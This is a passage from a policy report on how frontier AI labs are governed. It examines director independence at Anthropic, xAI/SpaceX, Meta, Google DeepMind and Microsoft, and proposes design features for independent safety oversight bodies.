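Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." On this view, the trustees are capable people who would notice dishonesty or mismanagement but might not recognise that a model was dangerous. He also reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will not slow development unless the whole industry does. If so, the trustees may have to decide whether to replace directors who are following the company's stated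 policy.

Defenders inside the company reply that the trust is a last-resort safeguard that keeps Anthropic committed to its mission, not a management body. That fairly describes what Anthropic set up, and such a safeguard needs technical experts less than a safety committee does. But it has to work when the trustees and the founders disagree, which is also when the founders would have the most reason to ask employees to help overrule the trust.

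The trust would matter much more after the founders leave. Once fewer than three founders remain and the Class F share lapses, no group will have a built-in majority of the general vote. The trust will still elect most of the board, and the shareholders' directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover of the board harder. The trustees at that point will have been chosen by people whom today's trustees appointed. If today's trustees make a habit of appointing people from outside the founders' circle, that could therefore have its greatest effect years from now, provided that the trustees also keep the trust's board seats filled.

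## Labs inside founder-controlled and larger companies

xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have no separate oversight body, so overseeing AI falls to the board of a company that also sells rocket launches, advertising or office software. That board appoints the company's chief executive, who usually chooses the head of the lab, so directors may rarely meet the people who train the models. AI safety is one item on a long agenda.

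Belonging to a large company can also make it easier for a lab to be cautious. Google could delay a model for six months and still support itself with advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no such income.

The entries below for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft reflect the position in 2025.

| Lab | Who controls the votes | Board committee closest to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Elon Musk, with about 82% of SpaceX's votes | None named in the prospectus; the whole board oversees major risks |
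| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% | Audit and risk oversight committee |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes between them | Risk and compliance committee, which Alphabet agreed to create in 2025 |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | Environmental, social and public policy committee, whose work includes responsible AI |

### What a judge found about Tesla's directors

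Much of what outsiders know about how Musk's directors oversee him comes from a lawsuit over his pay at Tesla, the electric car maker he also runs. In January 2018, Tesla's board gave him a pay plan worth up to $55.8 billion, 33 times as much as his previous plan. A shareholder, Richard Tornetta, sued. After a trial, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick ordered Tesla to cancel the plan (*Tornetta v. Musk*, 2024).

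Musk owned only 21.9% of Tesla, so he could not choose its directors by himself. McCormick had to decide whether Musk controlled the board's decision anyway, and examined each director's ties to him.

| Tesla director | Ties to Musk | McCormick's conclusion | On SpaceX's board in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimbal Musk | Brother | Not independent | No |
| Antonio Gracias | Over $1 billion in Musk's companies; close friend | Not independent | Yes |
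| James Murdoch | Friend; joined the board after a holiday with the Musks | Not independent | No |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | At least $75 million in Musk's companies besides Tesla; had known him for 15 years | Beholden to Musk on the pay plan | Yes |
| Robyn Denholm | No friendship; most of her wealth came from Tesla directors' pay | Beholden to Musk on the pay plan | No |
| Brad Buss | No friendship; about 44% of his wealth came from Musk's companies | Beholden to Musk on the pay plan | No |
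| Linda Johnson Rice | A friend of Gracias | No compromising ties | No |
| Steve Jurvetson | Not assessed, because he was on leave for long periods | None | Yes |

Gracias and Musk had spent Christmas together, stayed at each other's homes and taken their families on holiday to Africa and the Bahamas. Gracias had once lent Musk $1 million and could not remember whether he had charged interest. McCormick held that either the friendship or the investments alone would have made Gracias dependent on Musk. The friends in *Beam v. Stewart* had much weaker ties, and that case ended before the shareholder could question anyone under oath.

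The board gave the most work to the directors with the closest ties to Musk. Ehrenpreis and Gracias joined the group that developed the plan, while Denholm and Buss were "optional" attendees. Musk proposed the terms in a phone call with Ehrenpreis in April 2017, and the directors did not seriously consider a plan of any other size until Musk lowered his own request that November. He later described this as "me negotiating against myself". Ehrenpreis testified, "We were not on different sides of things." Tesla's general counsel, who carried messages between Musk and the directors, had been Musk's divorce lawyer.

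Denholm and Buss would pass most academic tests of social independence, yet they did not bargain with Musk either. Their pay as directors is one explanation. Denholm eventually made $280 million by selling some of her Tesla options, which she called "life-changing". McCormick also drew on research about the "superstar CEO", whom directors consider irreplaceable. Even directors without ties to such a CEO may hesitate to challenge them, for fear that a quarrel would hurt the company. The founders of AI labs may well have the same effect on their boards.

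The trial also covered how Tesla's board monitored Musk's public statements. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Musk of misleading investors in a post about taking Tesla private. To settle, Tesla agreed to add two independent directors and set up a committee of independent directors to oversee what he said publicly. Denholm, who became Tesla's chair, testified that she did not know whether the committee received all the reports it was supposed to. Musk decided which posts a company lawyer should see, and if the lawyer had not replied after a period Musk also chose, he posted anyway. The committee had little effect on Musk, even though a regulator had required it and its members were formally independent.

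Tesla's directors had a serious defence, which was that the plan paid Musk nothing unless Tesla's value rose. The full award required growth from about $50 billion to $650 billion, which Tesla achieved. McCormick replied that Musk's existing shares already gave him a huge reason to seek that growth, and that the board had never asked whether it needed the plan to keep him. After her ruling, holders of most of the shares without a conflict of interest approved the plan a second time, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, but McCormick found that Tesla had misled them about that vote too.

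In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the whole plan and awarded Tornetta $1 in damages. It objected to the remedy because cancelling the plan would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work. Bell, Kristy and Grasso, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*, note that the decision left many questions about controlling shareholders open. The court neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's account of the directors' ties, which therefore remains a trial judge's reading of the evidence.

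### The board now responsible for xAI

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. xAI had started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported that it had given up that status by May 2024.

Four of the nine people on Tesla's board in 2017 (Musk, Gracias, Ehrenpreis and Jurvetson) were also on SpaceX's eight-member board when it listed in June 2026. The overlap is greatest on the committee for pay and nominations. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists its members as Ehrenpreis, Gracias and Luke Nosek. Ehrenpreis and Gracias worked more closely on Musk's Tesla pay plan than any other directors, and they now help set his pay at SpaceX and recommend who else should oversee him.

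Reuters' *Factbox-IPO-bound SpaceX's board is stacked with Musk empire loyalists* reports that SpaceX has awarded Musk a billion restricted shares. He earns them by reaching targets that include a market value of $7.5 trillion and a colony of a million people on Mars, neither of which concerns the safety of xAI's models.

When SpaceX listed, its board classed five of its eight directors as independent, more than a controlled company needs. Roelof Botha joined the board and its audit committee on 16 June, days after the listing (Gibson, 2026, *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board*). Donald Harrison, a Google executive who had been a director since 2015, resigned in the autumn.

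| Director classed as independent | Ties to Musk or his companies |
|---|---|
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Sits on Tesla's board with Musk; invests in Musk's companies |
| Steve Jurvetson | Sat on Tesla's board with Musk from 2009 to 2020 |
| Luke Nosek | Co-founder of PayPal, as Musk was; his investment firm, Gigafund, focuses heavily on SpaceX |
| Roelof Botha | Musk recruited him to PayPal in 2000; former head of Sequoia Capital, which has invested in several of Musk's companies |
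| Randy Glein | Attended SpaceX board meetings as an observer from 2009; his firm, DFJ Growth, is an investor |

All of these five but Glein have worked with Musk or sat on another board with him. In Fracassi and Tate's sample, about 16% of directors had any tie to the chief executive. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX扩大董事会* (2026), describes Botha as an ally and longtime friend of Musk.

These directors' long experience with Musk may be valuable, because they have watched him take technical risks for more than a decade and several understand engineering. SpaceX paid its outside directors nothing for their board service in 2025, so they do not depend on directors' fees as Denholm and Buss did at Tesla. But many have a fortune in SpaceX shares. Nosek's 33 million shares were worth about $4.5 billion at the offering price of $135.

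Gracias, whom SpaceX does not class as independent, has the largest business ties. His firm, Valor, and its affiliates held about 503 million SpaceX shares before the listing, worth $68 billion at the offering price, though much of that belongs to Valor's investors. Valor also leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts together worth $20.2 billion, and xAI's side paid Valor $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the money from its listing, partly to repay debt held by Valor. If xAI slowed its training for safety reasons, it might need less equipment from Valor.

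Harrison had a different conflict. When SpaceX bought xAI, he became a director of a company that competes with Google in AI while he still worked for Google. American antitrust law restricts such positions, with the exceptions described earlier. He left without any disagreement with SpaceX, according to Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years* (2026).

SpaceX's prospectus lists only two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. The board can create others, but according to the filing, the full board oversees major risks and executives manage them. An xAI researcher worried about a dangerous model would have no obvious director to approach.

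Musk's control of the board could also outlast his large shareholding. Holders of Class B shares, nearly all of which are his, elect 51% of the directors. The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter that Class B holders would keep this right as long as a single Class B share existed (CII 2026). Suing the directors is hard too. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rulings on friendship would not bind the judges in a suit. Texas also lets a listed company bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set percentage, up to 3%. A 3% stake in SpaceX would cost more than $50 billion at the offering price.

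A possible merger with Tesla is testing how the board handles Musk's conflicts of interest. SpaceX set up a special committee to consider a merger, and Tesla set up its own to look at closer ties, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. This improves on the xAI deal, which had no such committee. A Chinese brief, 钛媒体's *SpaceX和特斯拉委派五名董事负责合并谈判*, names Botha and Glein as SpaceX's members, and Denholm and two others as Tesla's. Both companies left out the directors with the closest ties to Musk, but SpaceX's committee still includes an old friend of his, and Tesla's includes a director who, in McCormick's view, had failed to bargain with him.

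Musk has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity, and McCormick accepted that he sincerely believes it. But directors this close to him would be little check on him if he wanted to take a risk himself.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but casts about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. In 2019, about two-thirds of the votes from outside investors supported replacing him as chairman with an independent director, but the proposal failed. Meta is a controlled company, but Reuters notes that most of its directors have remained independent.

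Several of those directors came from venture capital or from Zuckerberg's circle. Marc Andreessen, a director since 2008, runs a venture firm that had invested in Instagram and Oculus before Meta, then called Facebook, bought them. Peggy Alford was finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation Zuckerberg founded with his wife. The stock exchange's employment test does not count that job, because her employer was not the company itself. Drew Houston, who runs the file-storage company Dropbox, is a friend of Zuckerberg, according to press reports.

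Meta also recruited directors from among its advisers. In 2024 its managers set up a group of four outsiders to advise them on AI and other technology. Two of them, the investor Charlie Songhurst and Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, joined the board in 2025. A third, Nat Friedman, became a Meta executive. Dina Powell McCormick, like Anthropic's former trustee Cuéllar, went from overseeing a company to working for it. She left Meta's board in December 2025 after eight months and became the company's president in January 2026.

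An earlier dispute shows how such ties can affect a negotiation. In 2016 Zuckerberg wanted Facebook to issue non-voting shares, which would let him give away most of his stock and keep control. The board appointed a committee of three directors to negotiate with him, including Andreessen and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who is now an OpenAI director. Court filings later revealed that Andreessen had texted Zuckerberg during the talks, telling him about the other members' concerns and coaching him on his arguments. The committee approved the plan. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify.

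Directors who disagree with Zuckerberg can argue with him or leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Kenneth Chenault, a former head of American Express, left after disagreements with Zuckerberg over the company's governance and its policies on political content. A resignation can alert the public, but it also removes a critic from the board.

Regulators can give directors some protection even at a founder-controlled company. When Facebook (now Meta) settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, it had to create a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee chooses the members, and removing one takes a supermajority. The arrangement doesn't cover dangerous AI capabilities, and Meta's separate Oversight Board, which rules on content, doesn't rule on the release of models.

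### Google DeepMind

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the London lab's founders tried to secure independent oversight by making an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published the board's membership. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met in 2015 at SpaceX's offices, and Elon Musk attended. That December, Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor, and the ethics board came to nothing. Its members came from the small group of people who knew and cared about advanced AI, some of whom were also likely to start or fund rival labs.

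The founders then spent years seeking a separate legal status with a structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind had little bargaining power, since it was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year and Google's parent had recently written off a £1.1 billion loan to it.

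One of DeepMind's experiments did produce outside scrutiny. In 2016 it invited a panel of unpaid public figures to review its work with British hospitals. The panel had a budget, could commission its own investigations and published critical annual reports. But it existed only because DeepMind wanted it, and it closed after Google announced in 2018 that it would absorb DeepMind's health team.

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The members were fairly distant from Google's managers, but the council could only give advice, and Google had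 not built enough support for it among its staff.

Internal committees now do most of the oversight at these labs. Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, and its co-founder Shane Legg leads an AGI Safety Council. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, bodies like these review the response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. Their members may know far more about the models than an outside director would, but they work for the company whose plans they review.

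Alphabet's board sits above them, and its documented ties are mostly to Page and Brin, not to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. John Hennessy, the chair, led Stanford's engineering school while the two founders were studying there and later became the university's president. John Doerr and Ram Shriram were early investors in Google and have been directors since the 1990s. All three joined long before Pichai became chief executive, so none is co-opted by Coles and colleagues' measure. They may find it easier to challenge Pichai than to challenge the founders, who can outvote all the other shareholders if they agree.

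Alphabet agreed to create its risk and compliance committee as part of settling a shareholder suit over antitrust violations, not because of concerns about AI. In 2024 Trillium, an investment firm, proposed adding AI oversight to the audit committee's formal duties. Alphabet opposed the proposal, and it failed.

### Microsoft

Microsoft has no founder with special voting rights. Its largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, each with less than a tenth of the shares, and Satya Nadella owns far too few to protect his job with his own votes. He is both chief executive and board chair, so a lead independent director heads the outside directors.

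Reid Hoffman has the most relevant tie on Microsoft's board, which he joined in 2017 after the company bought LinkedIn, which he had co-founded. In 2022 he co-founded the AI start-up Inflection with Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders. Two years later Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and reportedly agreed to pay the start-up about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, so Hoffman helps oversee a business run by his former co-founder.

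No single shareholder could remove Microsoft's directors for holding back a model. But the directors would still need the support of investors who bought the shares largely for growth. Their public policy committee also has to cover climate, human rights and regulation as well as AI.

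## How a safety oversight body could be composed and protected

To strengthen its overseers, a lab could change how it chooses them, how long they serve, what it pays them and what it lets them see. Such rules help insulate overseers from pressure by the people they oversee, but a body protected from one kind of pressure can still be exposed to another. For example, Anthropic's trustees own no shares in the company, but one of them left to take a job there. The rules also need to be in a charter, contract or legal settlement that someone other than the founders can enforce, because founders can get around a rule they are able to rewrite.

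### Disclosing and screening social ties

The easiest change is for a lab to publish the friendships, shared homes, past jobs and donations that connect each overseer to its founders, senior managers and large investors. Open Philanthropy set a precedent in 2017 when it disclosed its ties to OpenAI.

Disclosure helps outsiders decide how far to trust an overseer, but the experiment by Rose and colleagues suggests that it may make the overseer more lenient. Disclosure is therefore most useful before an appointment, while somebody can still turn the candidate down. It also intrudes on people's private lives, and some good candidates will refuse to make their friendships public.

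A screen goes further by excluding candidates with certain ties. A crude screen would exclude most AI specialists, as the scoring exercise with the invented safety committee showed. A better one would count only ties that involve real contact or money, such as living together, working on the same team, investing together or running a charity that the founders fund. It should cover ties to the chief executive, all the founders and the main investors. It would still miss friendships that nobody reports.

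A lab could also limit the number of insiders instead of banning them. American law does this for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Exactly two of its five members must be, or have been, certified public accountants. If one of them is the chair, he or she must have stopped practising at least five years before being appointed. The board therefore includes people who understand auditing, but they cannot outvote the others. An AI lab could apply the same limit to former employees of frontier labs.

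### Letting outsiders choose

Screening does not remove a director's gratitude to whoever offered them the seat, or their hope of keeping it. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2017), in *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, argue that this problem exists even when a director has no other tie to the controlling shareholder.

One proposal is to have a few "enhanced-independence" directors who answer at least partly to public investors, meaning shareholders other than the controlling shareholder. The law can give these investors no say, a veto or the full decision on each of a director's first appointment, reappointment and removal. That makes 27 possible combinations (3 × 3 × 3), and several countries and exchanges have tried one of them.

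| Rule | First appointment | Reappointment | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual American rule | Controller decides | Controller decides | Controller decides |
| Britain, from 2014 | Investors have a veto | Investors have a veto | Controller decides |
| Israel | Investors have a veto | Investors can decide | Investors have a veto |
| American Stock Exchange, 1976 to the mid-1980s | Investors decide | Investors decide | Investors decide |

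Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes. Under a veto rule, a candidate needs a majority of all the votes and a majority of the 40% held by others, so the founder can't elect anyone alone. Under the British version, however, if the two results conflict, the company can hold another vote after 90 days, and the founder's majority is then enough.

Bebchuk and Hamdani want the controller and the investors to agree on a director's first appointment, and the investors alone to decide on reappointment and removal. By then investors can judge what the director has done, and the director has no reason to please the controller. These directors would take the lead only where the controller's interests conflict with other shareholders', so the controller could still run the business.

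Outsiders do not always use such powers. Italian law reserves at least one board seat for minority shareholders, but a 2013 study found that they nominated candidates in only 40% of elections. Hamdani and a colleague found that institutional investors in Israel did not vote on directors even when they had a veto.

Delaware has moved in the opposite direction. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel explained on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance that, since Senate Bill 21, a controlling shareholder needs only two independent directors to approve most conflicted deals, and can select those two for the purpose. The main exception is a deal that forces the other shareholders to sell their shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) base further proposals on enhanced independence.

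The same method would work for AI safety if a state attorney general or a national academy of sciences held the veto instead of public investors. Investors are unsuitable because they also lose money when a model is delayed. The founders could propose candidates who understand the technology, and the veto holder could reject anyone too close to the founders. Founders would probably accept a veto more readily than an overseer they had no part in choosing.

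Having outsiders appoint an oversight body can tie it to politics, as has happened with the PCAOB. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chooses the board's members, which has kept audit firms from picking their own inspectors. But the SEC replaced all five members in 2018, removed the chair in 2021 and asked the next chair to resign in 2025, each time after a new president had taken office. A new member, Kyle Hauptman, was sworn in at the SEC in August 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*).

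The board's policies have changed along with its members. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported in August that the board planned to close the office that represents investors. The board has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Elected governments are entitled to change policy, and the 2024 rule may have cost more than it was worth. But an AI oversight body whose members changed with each president would struggle to hold a lab to a ten-year plan.

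Even so, the inspections seem to have improved audits. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. He reported that the auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might fail and found more weaknesses in clients' internal controls.

### Long terms and removal only for cause

Overseers limited to a single long term have no reappointment to seek. If they can also be removed only for proven misconduct or incapacity, they can make unpopular decisions without losing their seats. Suppose five overseers serve single ten-year terms, with one term ending every two years. A founder who influenced every new appointment would still need at least four years to fill three of the five seats. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so every seat could change hands within a year.

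Central banks have relied on long terms for decades, because governments tend to want lower interest rates before an election. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve single eight-year terms. But legal protections may matter less than how long governors actually stay. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found in 1992 that in developing countries a central bank's legal independence had little connection with inflation, while frequent changes of governor went with higher inflation. High inflation can also lead to a governor's removal, so the turnover may partly be a result of the inflation.

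Protection from removal works only if a court will enforce it. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice overturned Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor, who was under investigation for bribery, because Latvia had not shown enough evidence of misconduct. The PCAOB's members lost their protection in 2010, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the SEC must be able to remove them at will. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, which led to a dispute over what counts as cause for removal.

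A long term of office also doesn't stop a friend from asking for a favour. Arthur Burns had advised Richard Nixon for years before Nixon made him chair of the Federal Reserve in 1970. White House tapes recorded Nixon pressing him for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. Burns may have given in, or he may have misjudged inflation, but Nixon did not need to threaten his job to pressure him.

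In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) recommend that removing a member should require both a special majority and a special reason, which should never be the member's decisions. This could leave a lab stuck for years with a weak or lazy overseer. Knowledge of AI also dates quickly. A specialist who began a ten-year term in 2016 would have joined before the first GPT model existed. A single term of five or six years may be a reasonable compromise, provided the terms do not all end together.

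### Pay and later jobs

Fixed pay is an amount that the lab sets before the overseer's term begins and can't change in response to the overseer's decisions. It avoids the direct financial interest that comes with shares. Schuett and colleagues describe a wide range of pay. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, while members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly receive six-figure pay for part-time work.

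Low pay limits how much time a good candidate can give, but very high pay creates dependence, as with Robyn Denholm's Tesla options. Limiting members to a single term reduces this danger because they can't win reappointment by being agreeable. A rule on pay should also cover gifts to the charity or institute that employs the member.

*Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2019) proposes paying some directors mainly in long-term stock, so that they work as hard as the directors whom private equity firms put on the boards of companies they own. Stock pay makes sense for directors who judge business strategy, which is the paper's subject. On a safety body, it would give overseers a reason to approve a profitable but dangerous model.

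A bar on later employment is meant to stop overseers from favoring a lab because they hope to work there. Even a short bar would have ruled out Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's trust to its management. A case at the PCAOB shows the damage such hopes can do. In 2015 KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired a PCAOB employee who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to inspect. Others at the PCAOB leaked later lists, and according to prosecutors one of them was hoping for a job at KPMG. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly for using the lists to revise its work on those audits before the inspections.

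However, the prospect of a better job can also make people tougher. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who later moved to private law firms had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps because winning difficult cases advertised their skill. But these lawyers had hundreds of possible employers, while an AI safety expert may have only five or six, so offending one is a much bigger risk.

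A three-year ban on a lab hiring its former overseers would match the stock exchanges' waiting period for former employees. California, where many labs are based, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job, so it may be safer for the lab to promise in its charter not to hire former overseers than to make each overseer sign an agreement. Either way, some of the best candidates will refuse to serve, particularly mid-career researchers.

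### Separate boards, staff and information

Overseers who also sit on the commercial board have to judge plans they helped to make. Giving the two bodies separate members solves this, and Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that it can also make managers more willing to ask the commercial board for advice. But the safety body then loses first-hand knowledge of the business. A right to attend the commercial board's meetings and read its papers, like the one Zico Kolter has at OpenAI, would make up for some of that loss.

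Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a safety committee on its board, with three independent directors who are all experts on AI safety. The committee would recommend safety rules to the full board, order regular audits and consult outside experts. It is modeled on the audit committees of listed companies. Fan and Nguyen accept that this would cost start-ups money, but think the danger is serious enough to justify the expense.

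A legal requirement would cover labs whose founders would never volunteer for oversight, but the committee could only advise the board, which would still answer to the shareholders. Fan and Nguyen also suggest publishing a list of willing candidates on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, the investors' trade group. That would make candidates easier to find, but the people keeping the list would profit from fast growth and belong to a community that Fan and Nguyen themselves call "tight-knit".

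Overseers on any board need information that managers have not selected for them. Gilson and Gordon describe most directors as "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated", and use the bank JPMorgan Chase as an example. Between 1976 and 2017, its revenue grew from $1.8 billion to $99.6 billion and its workforce from about 10,000 to more than 250,000. Over roughly the same period, its board shrank from 24 members to about a dozen, and its directors failed to prevent the "London Whale" trades, which lost $6.2 billion in 2012.

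Adding directors would make the board unwieldy, so Gilson and Gordon propose adding staff. A few directors would sit on a strategy review committee, which would have its own analysis office inside the company and could hire consultants. Term limits would reduce the risk that managers win these directors over. *Closing the Information Gap* (2019) similarly argues that without dedicated help independent directors are "outgunned" by the executives they oversee. Nobody has yet tested Gilson and Gordon's full design at a large listed company. The design is also meant to help directors defend managers against activist investors, which has little to do with restraining managers.

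Meta's Oversight Board has had staff and money, though only to rule on content. Meta funds it through a trust, paying in several years in advance, so an angry executive can't immediately cut off salaries. The board had about $20 million a year when Schuett and colleagues described it. Its members help choose their successors, and Meta has agreed to follow their rulings on individual posts. But Meta appoints the trustees and decides whether to add money when the fund runs low.

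The board has published many rulings against Meta, so the protection seems to work for single cases. It has worked less well in giving the board information and a say in policy. In 2021, after journalists exposed cross-check, a system that gave prominent users special treatment, the board complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about it. In 2025 the board criticised Meta for hastily announcing major changes to its content rules outside its normal procedure. A lab's safety body could have the same problem if it could rule on a model's release but had to rely on news reports to learn about the training run.

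Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can delay information, omit it or bury it in long documents. They suggest that members attend research meetings, build relationships with trusted employees and act as a contact for whistleblowers. For a lab, that would mean letting any employee speak to the safety body without a manager present, and letting the body order its own tests of a model. Such access takes researchers' time and increases the risk of leaks. It may also make other teams less careful if they assume the safety body will catch their mistakes.

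Overseers without formal power can still resign in public. In 2022, nine of the 11 members of Axon's ethics board did so after the company announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools. Axon halted the project at around the same time, but was left without a functioning ethics board. A binding veto would let overseers block a plan without resigning, which they can do only once. A contract can grant such a veto, but if the lab breaks the contract, the usual remedy is damages, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might decide to pay.

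### How chief executives respond

A chief executive who can no longer choose friendly directors may choose friendly managers instead. In *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, Kim and Lu (2015) studied data from 1996 to 2006 on 1,035 American companies. About 17% of these companies lacked a majority of independent directors in 2001, and new stock exchange rules soon required them to have one.

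One study counted how many of the four highest-paid executives below the chief executive had reached that position under the current chief executive. In 2001 the share was 38% at the companies that had to change their boards. The rules requiring those changes raised it by about nine percentage points relative to the other companies, or roughly one extra appointee for every three companies. The new appointees also had more past ties to the chief executive through jobs, schools and clubs. Most of the executives they displaced stayed at the company in lower-ranking positions.

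The increase did not occur at companies where the chief executive's ties to the independent directors had grown. Kim and Lu infer that friends on the board and friends in management are substitutes. They suggest that chief executives want loyal managers partly because other managers might tell the board things the chief executive would rather keep quiet. They could not tell from their data who told the board what. Companies exempt from the rules because they had a controlling shareholder showed no similar change, which makes it more likely that the rules caused the increase.

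Among companies that had to change their boards and were hard for outsiders to understand, profits and market value did better where the chief executive gained more appointees in management. AI labs are also hard to understand, so a founder might have good business reasons for wanting a loyal team. But such a team would deprive the overseers of the independent-minded managers who, in Hoitash and Mkrtchyan's research, seemed to help boards most.

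The most important posts at a lab are those of the people who lead dangerous-capability testing and security. A lab could require the safety body's approval to hire them, set their pay or dismiss them, much as many audit committees approve these decisions for a company's chief internal auditor. Without such a rule, a founder could accept a very independent committee and then decide who reports to it. The rule would take some control over staff away from managers, and it might isolate the head of testing from colleagues.

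### Audits that do not depend on directors

An outside audit can catch problems that overseers miss or would rather not see. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It was the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement will apply regardless of who owns the lab, including where founders can replace the whole board.

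Few labs had voluntarily promised much of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Companies may do more than they write down, but outsiders can't hold them to practices they never promised.

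Vague policies will also make labs harder to audit. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. An auditor can check whether a lab ran a test it promised, but not whether it broke a promise to consider something. California can already fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy, which gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague. A safety body could make audits more useful by insisting on specific commitments.

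Auditors also have ties to the companies they audit. Gilson and Gordon note that managers usually have the main say in choosing a company's auditor. They also note that Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, let partners who depended on a client's fees overrule its accounting experts. AI auditing is a small, new business, so many of its staff may come from the labs or hope to work there. If the safety body chose the auditor, set the fee and received the report first, managers would have less influence over the result. The state could also publish a list of approved firms and assign one to each lab.

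A lab may train and release several models between annual audits. The auditor can show that the lab's procedures are sound, but somebody still has to decide between audits whether to stop a particular model.

### Two five-seat bodies

Suppose a lab creates a safety body with five members, and three votes are enough to block a release. The lab could fill the seats mainly with people who know AI or mainly with people who have few ties to the lab.

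| | Weighted to expertise | Weighted to distance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three AI safety researchers, a computer security specialist and a retired judge | One AI safety researcher, a retired judge, an air accident investigator, a former medicines regulator and an auditor |
| Typical ties | Four have friends or former colleagues at the lab | One does |
| Unsafe releases blocked, out of 100, using the lab's own information | 38 | 17 |
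| Unsafe releases blocked, out of 100, with a clear report from outside testers | 61 | 70 |

The last two rows use the invented percentages from the earlier comparison of a former lab researcher and a judge. With only the lab's information, each specialist objects to 48% of unsafe releases and each outsider to 27%. A report from outside testers raises these rates to 54% and 63%. The table shows the chance that at least three of the five members object if all five decide separately.

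The expert body is better when it has to find the dangers itself, because its members know what to look for. But four of the five come from one small field, so they may share a mistaken belief about a test, or each may wait for somebody else to confront a mutual friend. If they choose their own successors, the judge's seat may be the only one that ever goes to an outsider. A veto over appointments and a ban on later jobs at the lab would help this body most.

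The distant body's weakness is that it has only one AI researcher. In a real meeting, the researcher could explain a danger to the other four members, and the body would then do much better than the table suggests. But if the researcher is ill, has a conflict of interest or decides to keep quiet, the others may not notice that an important test is missing. Managers could also wear the others down with technical detail. A second researcher from outside the lab's circle would reduce both risks but would take one outsider's seat.

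The distant body depends far more on having its own staff and testers. With them, it blocks 70 of the 100 unsafe releases. If the lab later cut the budget for those staff and testers, the same five people would block only 17, even with no change to the rules about who can serve.
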